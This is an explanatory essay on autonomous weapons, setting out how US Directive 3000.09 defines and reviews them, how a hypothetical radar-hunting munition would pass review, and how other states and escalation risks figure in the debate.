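# Autonomous weapons, unforeseen escalation and the military approval process

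## What autonomous weapons are and what the dispute is about

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once it has been activated. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office behind the revision, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He said many of these weapons use fixed rules rather than machine learning. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that newer weapons that can spot and pursue targets by themselves are in use in Ukraine, though people still take part at some point in each attack.

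States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to work for two more years on an international instrument, but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The underlying dispute is over whether the caution of armed forces keeps such weapons safe, or whether the gravest dangers arise from interactions between opposing forces, which no single military can control by being cautious.

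### Who selects the target

The US definitions distinguish weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the directive, defines target selection in its glossary as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon makes the selection itself. Software does not count as an operator. Although the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

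A particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a missile against the column now crossing a certain bridge has therefore selected the target. If the officer instead sends it to destroy any tank of a given model in the valley, the missile selects the target.

A supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop it while it works. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones and uses the popular labels for the three classes: human in the loop (semi-autonomous), on the loop (supervised) and out of the loop (autonomous). In the directive, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, which is clearer because being able to stop a weapon does not change who picked its target. The labels are not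 official, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

A weapon can be classed as "semi-autonomous" even if no human supervises it after launch. Horowitz gave Schneider the example of a radar-homing missile. A pilot fires it at a place where he or she believes there is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. If the radar is on the roof of a school, the missile cannot detect that.

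A decision-support system differs from all of these because it is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees; current ones learn patterns from data. One example it gives is MetaConstellation, made by the software company Palantir, which merges feeds from satellites, radars and acoustic detectors and uses image recognition to find and track vehicles, but does not fire weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn place these systems at an earlier stage of military action than the use of weapons. Leaders first decide to begin an operation. Staffs then choose targets, sometimes with software, and pass them to operators.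 Only after these steps does anyone use a weapon, which may or may not be autonomous.

In a networked force that separation is harder to keep. On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group on these weapons agreed on its own characterization: a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by the person operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari observes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" and that the agreed text does not. He argues that, read literally, the text could cover a sensor or an analysis program that is merely capable of feeding data to an autonomous weapon. A program that only recommends targets might then count as part of a weapon, depending on what it is connected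 to.

### Four weapons on the scale

The naval mine is the oldest of the four weapons considered here. After a crew lays it, nobody watches it, and usually nobody can stop it. A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, while an influence mine senses the magnetic field, noise or water pressure of a passing ship and explodes when the readings match its settings. Whether a mine selects its targets is debatable, but an influence mine set to ignore small craft and respond to large ones comes closer to doing so than a contact mine does. The Department of Defense has avoided the question by leaving mines out of the directive's scope.

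The Phalanx is a radar-guided rotary cannon that defends a ship against missiles in the last seconds of their approach. In automatic mode, its radar detects incoming objects, its computer uses their speed and course to work out which ones threaten the ship, and the gun fires. According to Horowitz, an operator switches this mode on when too many missiles are coming in at once. The crew can also switch it off, so the Phalanx is a supervised autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Kahn group it with the Patriot air-defence missile, also from the 1980s, as a weapon that can detect and fire at a threat faster than any human.

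The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. It attacks air-defence radars, and the unit that launches it does not need to know where they are. The drone circles until it picks up emissions that match the signals in its memory, then dives on their source. Horowitz's radar-homing missile homes on the same kind of signal, and no one supervises either weapon after launch. Yet the missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot had a particular radar in mind, while the Harpy counts as autonomous because it found the radar by itself. Since the distinction depends on what the operator knew, the directive relies on tactics and procedures for missiles that lock on after launch, to make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker turns on.

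An officer programs the Harpy with an area and a set of radar signals, but this is not target selection. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a December 2025 negotiating draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, treats a system as autonomous even when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The last example is a drone that locks on to a target in its final seconds of flight. The operator steers by video until a vehicle comes into view, then marks it. Software tracks the vehicle and guides the drone into it, even if jamming has cut the radio link. The Bumblebee, a drone in service in Ukraine, works broadly in this way. Transformer reports that once a human has selected the target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack alone. This makes it semi-autonomous. But if the drone loses its lock behind a line of trees and the software lets it attack the next vehicle of the same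 type, the drone has selected a target itself. It then belongs in the same category as the Harpy, even though no part of it has changed.

### Autonomy by function, and its bounds

The Congressional Research Service explains that the US categories are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. Of these four examples, the weapon with image-recognition software is therefore the least autonomous, while the one that may contain little more than a magnetic sensor and a detonator is, on a plain reading of the definition, fully autonomous.

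It helps to think of autonomy as a property of a weapon's individual functions. An attack involves searching for targets, selecting one and striking it, and a machine can do any of these while people do the others. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Horowitz and Kahn therefore prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has, instead of whether it is autonomous. By their account, this year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic arose partly from the difference between the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems".

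How much discretion a weapon has depends also on its bounds: what it can attack, over what area and for how long.

| Weapon | What it can attack | Where | For how long | Operator's part after activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Any vessel that sets off its trigger | The spot where it lies | Months or years | None |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Fast objects approaching the ship | Close to the ship | Until the crew switches the mode off | Watches and can stop it |
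| Harpy | Radars with matching signals | The area it searches | Until its fuel runs out | None |
| Drone with final lock-on | The object the operator marked | The last stretch of flight | Seconds | Marks the target, then may lose contact |

The time limit matters most where the surroundings change. A commander who turns on a Phalanx can see roughly what is in the sky, but one who lays a mine is in effect guessing which ships will pass it months later. To address this, the directive requires systems to complete an attack within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and otherwise to break off or seek further input.

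In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons more tightly, to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It reasons that these objects remain military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. It also proposes a ban on weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, a phrase from the treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Limiting the type of target does not, however, protect what is next to it, since a military radar on a school roof is still military by nature.

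### Four kinds of unforeseen outcome

An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack. The directive exists largely to make such attacks rarer and less harmful. The department lists many possible causes, including human error, faulty software, lost communications, jamming, decoys, enemy infiltration of the supply chain and situations nobody anticipated. The directive's glossary defines "minimizing" failure as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so the department is not committed to eliminating these attacks entirely.

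The simplest case is a single mistaken attack, such as a Harpy diving on a neutral state's radar or a ship's gun firing at a friendly aircraft. The harm may be terrible, but it is limited to what one warhead or one burst of fire can do, and the crew can stop and find out what went wrong.

The same mistake can also repeat across many units. Human crews make mistakes too, but they usually make different ones, whereas a thousand drones running the same recognition software share its flaws. If that software mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, every drone that encounters such a vehicle under the same conditions may attack it, perhaps before anyone has read the first report. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes many identical systems fail in the same way at the same time.

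When opposing systems interact, they can produce behaviour that neither side's designers planned, even if each system works exactly as intended. For example, one side's drones may change course in response to the other side's air defences, which then respond to the change. The designers could not have tested the combination, because neither side had the other's software. In the extreme hypothetical case, called a flash war, automated systems start or widen a conflict faster than people can intervene.

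Political or military escalation again involves human decisions. Inadvertent escalation is the widening of a conflict through actions not meant to widen it. For example, a government that learns a foreign weapon has struck its ship must decide what the strike meant, and may conclude that it was deliberate. Such a crisis can grow out of any of the other outcomes. It can also begin without a malfunction, when leaders take a risk with an uncrewed aircraft that they would not have taken with a pilot aboard and misjudge how the other side will respond.

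### The two positions

Horowitz represents the view that military institutions can be trusted. On this view, an unreliable weapon is of little use to the people who have to fight with it, because it wastes the attack and may kill their own side. Commanders and procurement officials therefore have reasons apart from law or ethics to demand proof that a weapon works. Reviews and tests make that demand routine, and most weapons that would surprise their users never reach the field. Horowitz and Kahn accordingly treat testing and evaluation as a precondition of using a weapon. Certain autonomous weapons also need extra approval from top Pentagon officials, and CSIS, writing before the 2023 revision, called this senior review "incredibly rigorous". The US government has gone further, arguing in a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service that automated identification and tracking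 can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Horowitz knows the review process from the inside, but he is also defending a policy for which he was responsible.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, and the German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer are among the best-known proponents of the other view, which emphasises speed and interaction. They argue that automation shortens the time people have to understand events, and that each side's gain in speed presses the other to match it. In their account, the two sides' systems then interact in combinations that nobody has tried, and leaders mistake a malfunction for an ordered action and respond before they can learn otherwise. A paper in The Forge, an Australian military journal, sets out a version of the argument with three mechanisms: leaders take more risks when none of their own people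 are in danger, opponents mistake machine errors for deliberate attacks, and automated command systems speed up the fighting. On this view, escalation could occur even if both militaries were careful.

Many writers accept parts of both positions. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive, which suggests he sees some value in internal rules. Summarizing his conversation with Horowitz, Schneider places the real risk less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much, which is a worry about military institutions. The Forge article argues that automation drives escalation, but it also cites war games in which Erik Lin-Greenberg found that officers retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. One can consistently believe that review stops most bad weapons and that good ones could still start a war.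 The disagreement is over how much of the total danger one military's procedures can address, and the answer may well be different for a single mistaken attack than for a crisis between two states.

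## How a military approves an autonomous weapon

Every weapon the US military buys goes through the ordinary acquisition process, which includes tests, safety checks and a legal review. For certain autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before full development begins and again before troops receive it. In 2012 no other country had published such a detailed policy, Human Rights Watch notes. When the department revised the directive in 2023, it cited changes in technology, its own structure and the security environment but said the core was unchanged, ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text again, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The new version had still not appeared at the end of September,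 according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, so the 2023 text is the one that outsiders can examine.

### The two gates

Three officials must agree before a weapon is developed, and three must agree before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose staff buys and maintains equipment, for the fielding decision. Under the 2012 version of the policy, the same three officials made both decisions, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs filled the role the vice chairman has now.

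The review required before formal development comes fairly late. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a product for production. For smaller ones, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the early technology phase. Engineers can therefore build and test early versions before any of the three officials reviews the weapon. The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however it was acquired, including through a prototype project. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. The 2012 glossary did not define the word, so the new definition makes it harder to send a prototype to war without a review.

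Before development, the officials judge a design and a set of plans. The service that wants the weapon must show that commanders and operators can exercise human judgment over its use, and that the weapon will attack only within the time and area they intend. It must also explain how the weapon's design and planned use limit the danger to people and objects that are not targets. The officials check the safety features, the protection against tampering and hacking, and the test plan, which must include realistic enemy action and be stricter where a mistaken attack would do more harm. If the weapon uses AI, the service needs a plan for meeting the department's AI ethics principles. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

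Before fielding the weapon, the service must go beyond plans and demonstrate, with trained people and the actual controls, that operators can use it with appropriate care and within the law. The controls must clearly show the weapon's state and how to switch its functions on and off. Test results must cover performance under realistic conditions and show that programmers can change the software quickly if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The legal review must also be complete.

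The 2023 revision also added a requirement that a monitoring scheme be in place before fielding to catch changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data or how units use it. Practice may lag behind this requirement. Three of ten officials working on military AI projects told Congress's audit agency that they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Not all ten projects were weapons.

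Human Rights Watch objects that the department has weakened its wording about tests. In 2012 the department wrote that its measures would "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated and are robust, but in 2023 it promised only "sufficient confidence". The newer phrase is indeed weaker, but it is also more accurate, since no programme of tests can ensure how a weapon will behave in a war. The problem is that the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient or set a maximum failure rate.

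A working group, also added in 2023, supports the three officials at both review stages. Its members come from the policy, research and acquisition staffs, the general counsel's office, the chief AI officer's staff, the operational test office and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving military personnel, so the group includes no outside experts. It helps prepare the reviews and gives advice but does not vote on the weapon. A service can also ask the group early on whether a weapon needs senior review and what objections to expect.

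### Human judgment as the standard

The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that it does not require manual control. A person therefore does not have to approve each attack. For example, an officer might study an area, conclude that only enemy radars are operating there and launch a munition to hunt them. The officer may have exercised enough judgment even if no one knows which radar the munition will strike.

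The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. A good argument for this flexibility is that a rule requiring a person to approve every shot would forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode, which exists because a crew cannot approve shots fast enough. But Human Rights Watch is right that the directive states neither what level is appropriate nor who decides. For a weapon in senior review, the three officials in effect decide. For other weapons, the service largely decides itself, and two services could reach opposite conclusions about similar weapons without either breaking a rule.

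Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes such a position to Directive 3000.09 itself. These statements may fairly describe how units work today, but the directive contains no such rule, so the department could abandon the practice without changing the text.

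### Exemptions and the waiver

Senior review is the default for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of use:

- semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that attack objects in local defence against sudden or massed attacks, to protect either fixed sites with people present or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard;
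- supervised autonomous weapons that attack objects in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against objects.

The 2012 version had no exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The 2023 version adds one, which is in one respect broader than the exemption for crewed platforms because it does not require that the defence be local or that the attack be sudden or massed. The older exemption is easy to justify, because people may die if the gun cannot fire until someone decides. That reason does not apply to a robot boat with nobody aboard, although a navy that expects to lose many such boats will want them to defend themselves. The 2023 version also exempts networked weapons located away from the site or ship they protect.

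In both versions, the exemptions for supervised defence do not cover weapons that select people as targets. The 2012 text excluded "humans as targets" outright, and the 2023 text limits exempt weapons to targeting materiel, the military term for equipment. An attacking aircraft counts as materiel even with a pilot inside, so an exempt weapon can still kill people.

The 2023 text also omits a rule about drones that lose contact with their operators. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform never select a new target by itself after communications failed. A drone designed to select new targets by itself after losing contact would now have an autonomous mode, and would therefore need senior review unless another exemption applied.

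As a result, many familiar weapons never reach senior review. The Phalanx on a crewed ship is exempt as supervised defence, and so is a Patriot battery that guards a base against incoming missiles. Radar-homing missiles fired at a known radar are exempt as semi-autonomous weapons, as are drones that strike only what the operator has marked. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones or decision-support systems that do not count as part of a weapon. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency either. The review therefore applies mainly to weapons that search for their own targets and those that select people. In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo it.

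Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The department's rules must also require a written finding that the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service describes senior review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons, which fits the directive's 2012 wording better than its 2023 wording. Such disagreements are common. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and under the directive the definition determines who reviews a weapon.

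The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or say when a waiver expires. Unlike the 2012 waiver clause, the 2023 clause does not expressly preserve the legal review, but another paragraph of the 2023 text still makes the services responsible for a legal review of every such weapon they acquire or modify. The waiver clause also does not apply to the testing requirements, which are in a separate section. A waiver therefore means that senior officials outside the programme do not compare the evidence with the directive's list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver.

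### A radar-hunting munition in review

The Magpie is a hypothetical loitering munition for the US Army. Before launch, an officer enters a search area, a time limit of 40 minutes and a list of twelve enemy radar types. The Magpie then hunts for those radars without a radio link, as the Harpy does.

The Army first has to classify the Magpie. Like the Harpy, it is autonomous, because the officer chooses which types of radar it can attack rather than particular radars. The exemptions don't apply because the Magpie isn't defensive and nobody supervises it, so it needs both approvals.

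Before development, the Army describes who will launch the Magpie and what that person must know about the area. It also explains that the Magpie disarms itself and crashes after 40 minutes. A reviewer might ask about a civilian air-traffic radar whose signal resembles one of the twelve radar types on the list. The Army could drop that type from the list or forbid launches near airports. The Army's test plan has to include enemy crews who switch their radars off and decoys that imitate radar signals.

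Two years later the Army returns with results. Suppose the Magpie dived on a decoy in one run out of ten. This may be acceptable if decoys stand in empty fields and unacceptable if the enemy puts them on apartment buildings. The directive does not settle the matter, so the officials have to decide whether to approve the weapon, approve it for a narrower use or send it back.

Changes to the design alter what the Army has to do. Every version below still needs testing and a legal review.

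| Version of the Magpie | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| As first designed | Autonomous | Both gates |
| Operator can watch it and call off a dive | Supervised autonomous | Both gates |
| Operator must select each radar | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Software also selects people | Autonomous | New review at both gates |
| Update within the scope of the earlier approval | Autonomous | None |
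| Update that takes the target list substantially outside that scope | Autonomous | New review at both gates |

The Magpie still needs a senior review if an operator supervises it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons that use lethal force cover only defence. Requiring the operator to select each radar removes the need for that review, because it makes the weapon semi-autonomous. But if the Army later adds a mode that lets the munition continue on its own when jamming cuts the link, the Magpie becomes an autonomous weapon again and needs both approvals.

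If the Army wants the Magpie to recognize and attack the soldiers who run the radars, the intended targets differ substantially from those the officials approved, so the directive requires a new review. It does not forbid the weapon. A supervised gun that protects a base from drones needs no senior review, but it would need one if its software were changed to select people. A semi-autonomous weapon that attacks only people an operator has selected does not need review by the three officials.

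Software updates are the hardest case. An update that adds a slightly changed signal from one of the twelve radars probably stays within the original approval, but one that adds eight more radar types, some of which also serve civilian airports, probably needs a new review. A new review is required if the change makes the weapon "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, but the directive does not define the phrase. The same test applies to changes in algorithms, missions, surroundings and expected enemy countermeasures. The service makes the first judgment, and it has a reason to find the change small because a new review takes time. It can ask the working group but does not have to. The directive also requires that programmers be able to change the software quickly. This is sensible when an enemy alters its radar signals every week, but each change raises the question of whether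 a new review is needed.

### Weapons legal review

The legal review has a separate origin in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, the article requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

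Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then apply general rules, under which a weapon is unlawful if by its nature it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or if its users cannot direct it at a military target and limit its effects as the law requires. Parties to the protocol must also consider whether it would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The lawyers judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, so a rifle is not unlawful just because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

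Approving a weapon does not make every attack with it lawful. The commander still has to verify that the target is military, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and take precautions. Reviewing a rifle is easy to separate from judging an attack with it, but the Magpie's software does part of the commander's task, so the lawyers reviewing it need to know how often and under what conditions it confuses military and civilian radars. They may approve it with restrictions, such as a minimum distance from airports. They cannot decide in advance whether an attack on a particular radar beside a school would be lawful, so someone must consider that before launch.

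The treaty lets each state choose its own review procedure, does not require states to publish their findings, and creates no body to check them. Only a minority of its parties are known to have a standing procedure. Some reviews may consist of a few lawyers reading the manufacturer's test data, and outsiders cannot easily tell these from thorough ones.

Reviewers also have limited time. Many counter-drone weapons that guard bases are likely to be exempt from senior review, which makes the ordinary legal and safety reviews their main hurdle. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to shorten those reviews. Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department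 of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approving officials must treat delay as a risk and grant interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable danger. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Ten days may be plenty for a familiar gun with familiar ammunition, but it is probably too short for lawyers who must first learn how new recognition software fails.

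### Procedures in other countries

Britain is a party to the protocol, and military lawyers at its doctrine centre carry out the Article 36 reviews. Its other main procedure is set out in the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936, published in November 2024. The directive applies to AI across the ministry, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It requires military organizations to name senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. It builds on a 2022 policy of opposing AI-enabled weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement".

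The British and American rules therefore apply to different systems. The British directive, JSP 936, covers software that recommends targets to a staff officer because the software uses AI. In the United States, the same software needs senior review only if it counts as part of an autonomous weapon. An older munition that follows fixed rules may fall outside JSP 936 and still need senior review in the United States. Britain's phrase about human involvement is no more exact than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", and officials in both countries have to decide case by case what their phrase means.

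In a 2019 paper to the UN expert group, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". It begins with legal review and design, continues through testing, training and the rules for a particular operation, and ends with an evaluation after the weapon has been used. Australia counts the orders and limits that commanders set during an operation as part of this control. This approach is useful because a weapon's safety also depends on how it is used after approval, but the paper does not show how strictly Australia applies these controls.

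Far less is public about how China, Russia and Israel approve autonomous weapons. None appears to have published a procedure comparable to the American one, with named officials, exemptions and a list of required evidence. China and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I and so have to review new weapons, but outsiders know little about who does this or whether the lawyers have ever stopped a weapon. China has proposed at the UN to prohibit weapons that combine certain extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started. This ban would not cover most existing designs. Israel is not a party to the protocol. It has said that its military lawyers review new weapons, but it does not publish the reviews. These states may have strict internal procedures that researchers cannot check, but an adversary cannot count on them.

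### Questions outside the procedure

The American procedure gives considerable attention to the enemy. The Department of Defense wants weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 text linked such behaviour to how complex surroundings affect the weapon. A tester could reasonably take those surroundings to include an opponent's automated air defence.

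But in all these passages the enemy is someone who tries to defeat the weapon. Neither gate's list includes the question of what happens when the weapon and another automated system react to each other. The directive's main text does not mention escalation. The Magpie's reviewers would have to consider whether the enemy can fool it with a decoy, but not whether a dozen Magpies circling near a border might cause an automated air-defence network to open fire.

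The definition of an unintended engagement helps to explain this. Human Rights Watch criticized the 2023 wording because it refers to force "against" unintended targets, while the older text referred to force "resulting in damage" to them. It argued that accidental harm to civilian property might no longer be covered. The worry seems overstated, since both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage. More importantly, neither version covers how the other side interprets a strike. If a Magpie destroys exactly the radar that its commander wanted destroyed, and the other government mistakes the strike for the start of a general attack, no unintended engagement has occurred, because the weapon did what its users intended.

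The officials approve a design, and their criteria are the same whether the Army buys a hundred Magpies or a hundred thousand. They could demand stronger evidence for the larger purchase, because the test standard depends on the possible consequences of a mistaken attack. But the text does not require them to add up those consequences across a fleet that shares the same software, or to examine how the Magpie will behave alongside other approved weapons. The three officials do not examine the designs of exempt weapons at all.

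They are free to ask such questions. The Joint Staff's strategy and planning office is represented in the working group, and the under secretary for policy could refuse a weapon because it would be dangerous in a crisis. The directive also requires the combatant commanders, who direct US operations around the world, to integrate autonomous weapons into their mission planning as appropriate. A planner at one of these headquarters may be the first to notice that three separately approved systems are about to operate in the same strait, opposite an automated coastal defence. By then all three have been fielded, and the directive does not require anyone to test them together.

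## What the approval record shows

Those who trust armed forces with autonomous weapons rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Commanders distrust weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict.
2. Reviewers demand evidence before they approve a weapon.
3. The services therefore drop weak designs, or narrow what those designs may attack.
4. So the weapons that reach troops are safe enough to use.

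The argument relies mostly on self-interest and would hold even if officers were not humane, so it is stronger than an appeal to military ethics would be. An unreliable weapon endangers the side that uses it, and a programme manager who cannot show test results may lose the budget to a rival who can.

Even so, the premises do not fully support the conclusion. Reviewers may scrutinize the weapons they see while riskier ones bypass review through an exemption. A weapon can also pass every test and then encounter conditions that no one tested. And "safe enough" depends on who bears the risk, since a commander may accept a failure rate over an enemy town that he or she would never accept over friendly troops.

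### Do commanders distrust what they cannot predict?

Senior officers express this distrust in public. At a special forces conference in Tampa in 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He could also imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit. His caution therefore depends on how confident people are in AI, and that confidence can come from thorough testing or merely from a run of missions in which nothing went wrong.

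The Pentagon's planning documents offer less direct evidence. In 2022 the department published a plan for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, explains that the plan presents trust as a way to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed up adoption. The hesitancy was presumably real, since officials planned to overcome it, but they evidently see it as an obstacle as well as a safeguard.

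Commanders have trusted some weapons that act alone. The US Navy kept the CAPTOR mine in service for about two decades from the late 1970s. The mine was anchored to the seabed, where it detected submarines by sound and released a homing torpedo at any it classified as hostile, with no crew watching. The Navy could plan to lay such mines where enemy submarines would pass and its own would not. This suggests that commanders care more about how well they can predict what a weapon will encounter than about how autonomous it is.

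### Weapons that the services gave up

Three American projects often serve as evidence of restraint: the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, the LOCAAS munition and the SWORDS ground robot. The services abandoned each for a different mix of reasons.

The Navy introduced the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the early 1980s to sink Soviet warships beyond the horizon, at ranges of up to about 450 kilometres. The flight took around half an hour, long enough for a ship moving at 30 knots to travel almost 30 kilometres, so the missile flew to where the ship was likely to be and searched for it by radar. A crew might have been aiming at a particular cruiser, but the missile could find a freighter first, and its seeker was not good at telling the two apart. A captain had reason to fear hitting a neutral ship or wasting a scarce missile that found no target.

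The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s. By then the Soviet fleet was no longer the main threat, and the Navy wanted its Tomahawks for targets on land. The safety worry was real and had a technical cause, but the change of mission is enough to explain the withdrawal. When China's growing fleet revived the need for anti-ship missiles, the United States bought the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), with sensors meant to pick out a particular ship, and developed a new anti-ship Tomahawk. The Navy had waited to return to long-range missiles that search for ships until it had both a need for them and better seekers, which is roughly what defenders of institutional caution would predict.

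LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, came closer to the weapons that worry critics today. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin worked on it from the 1990s into the 2000s. An aircraft would release several of these small jet-powered munitions. Each would scan the ground with a laser, compare the shapes it found with stored models of vehicles such as missile launchers, and attack a match.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a search is hard. Suppose the software mistakes a harmless object for a target once in every 200 square kilometres on average, and that the mistakes fall at random. A munition that searches 100 square kilometres with no real target in them will average half a mistake, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. Engineers can make the software stricter, but then it misses more real launchers. The same trade-off applies to any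 munition that searches a wide area.

Later test versions of LOCAAS carried a data link that let an operator intervene. The Air Force never bought the weapon in quantity. Plausible reasons include a shortage of money, doubts about the recognition software and unease about letting the weapon search for targets unsupervised, but it is not clear from the public record which mattered most. Safety concerns are also hard to separate from technical ones, because the same error can waste the munition and kill a bystander.

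SWORDS was a tracked robot armed with a machine gun. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. A soldier drove the robot, aimed the gun and fired it by remote control, so it was not an autonomous weapon. In 2008 an Army official told a robotics conference that the gun had moved without a command. He added that after one really bad event, it can take 10 or 20 years before anyone is allowed to try again. Press reports that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq were wrong. The Army said that the movements had occurred in earlier testing, that they had causes such as a loose wire, and that engineers had fixed the problems before the robots deployed.

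The robots never fired in combat, and the Army did not pay for a larger fleet. Service culture and money explain this better than the fault does, since the fault had a known cause and a remedy. The official's forecast was fairly accurate. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* includes a photograph of a robotic combat vehicle in an Army live-fire exercise in 2021, thirteen years after he spoke.

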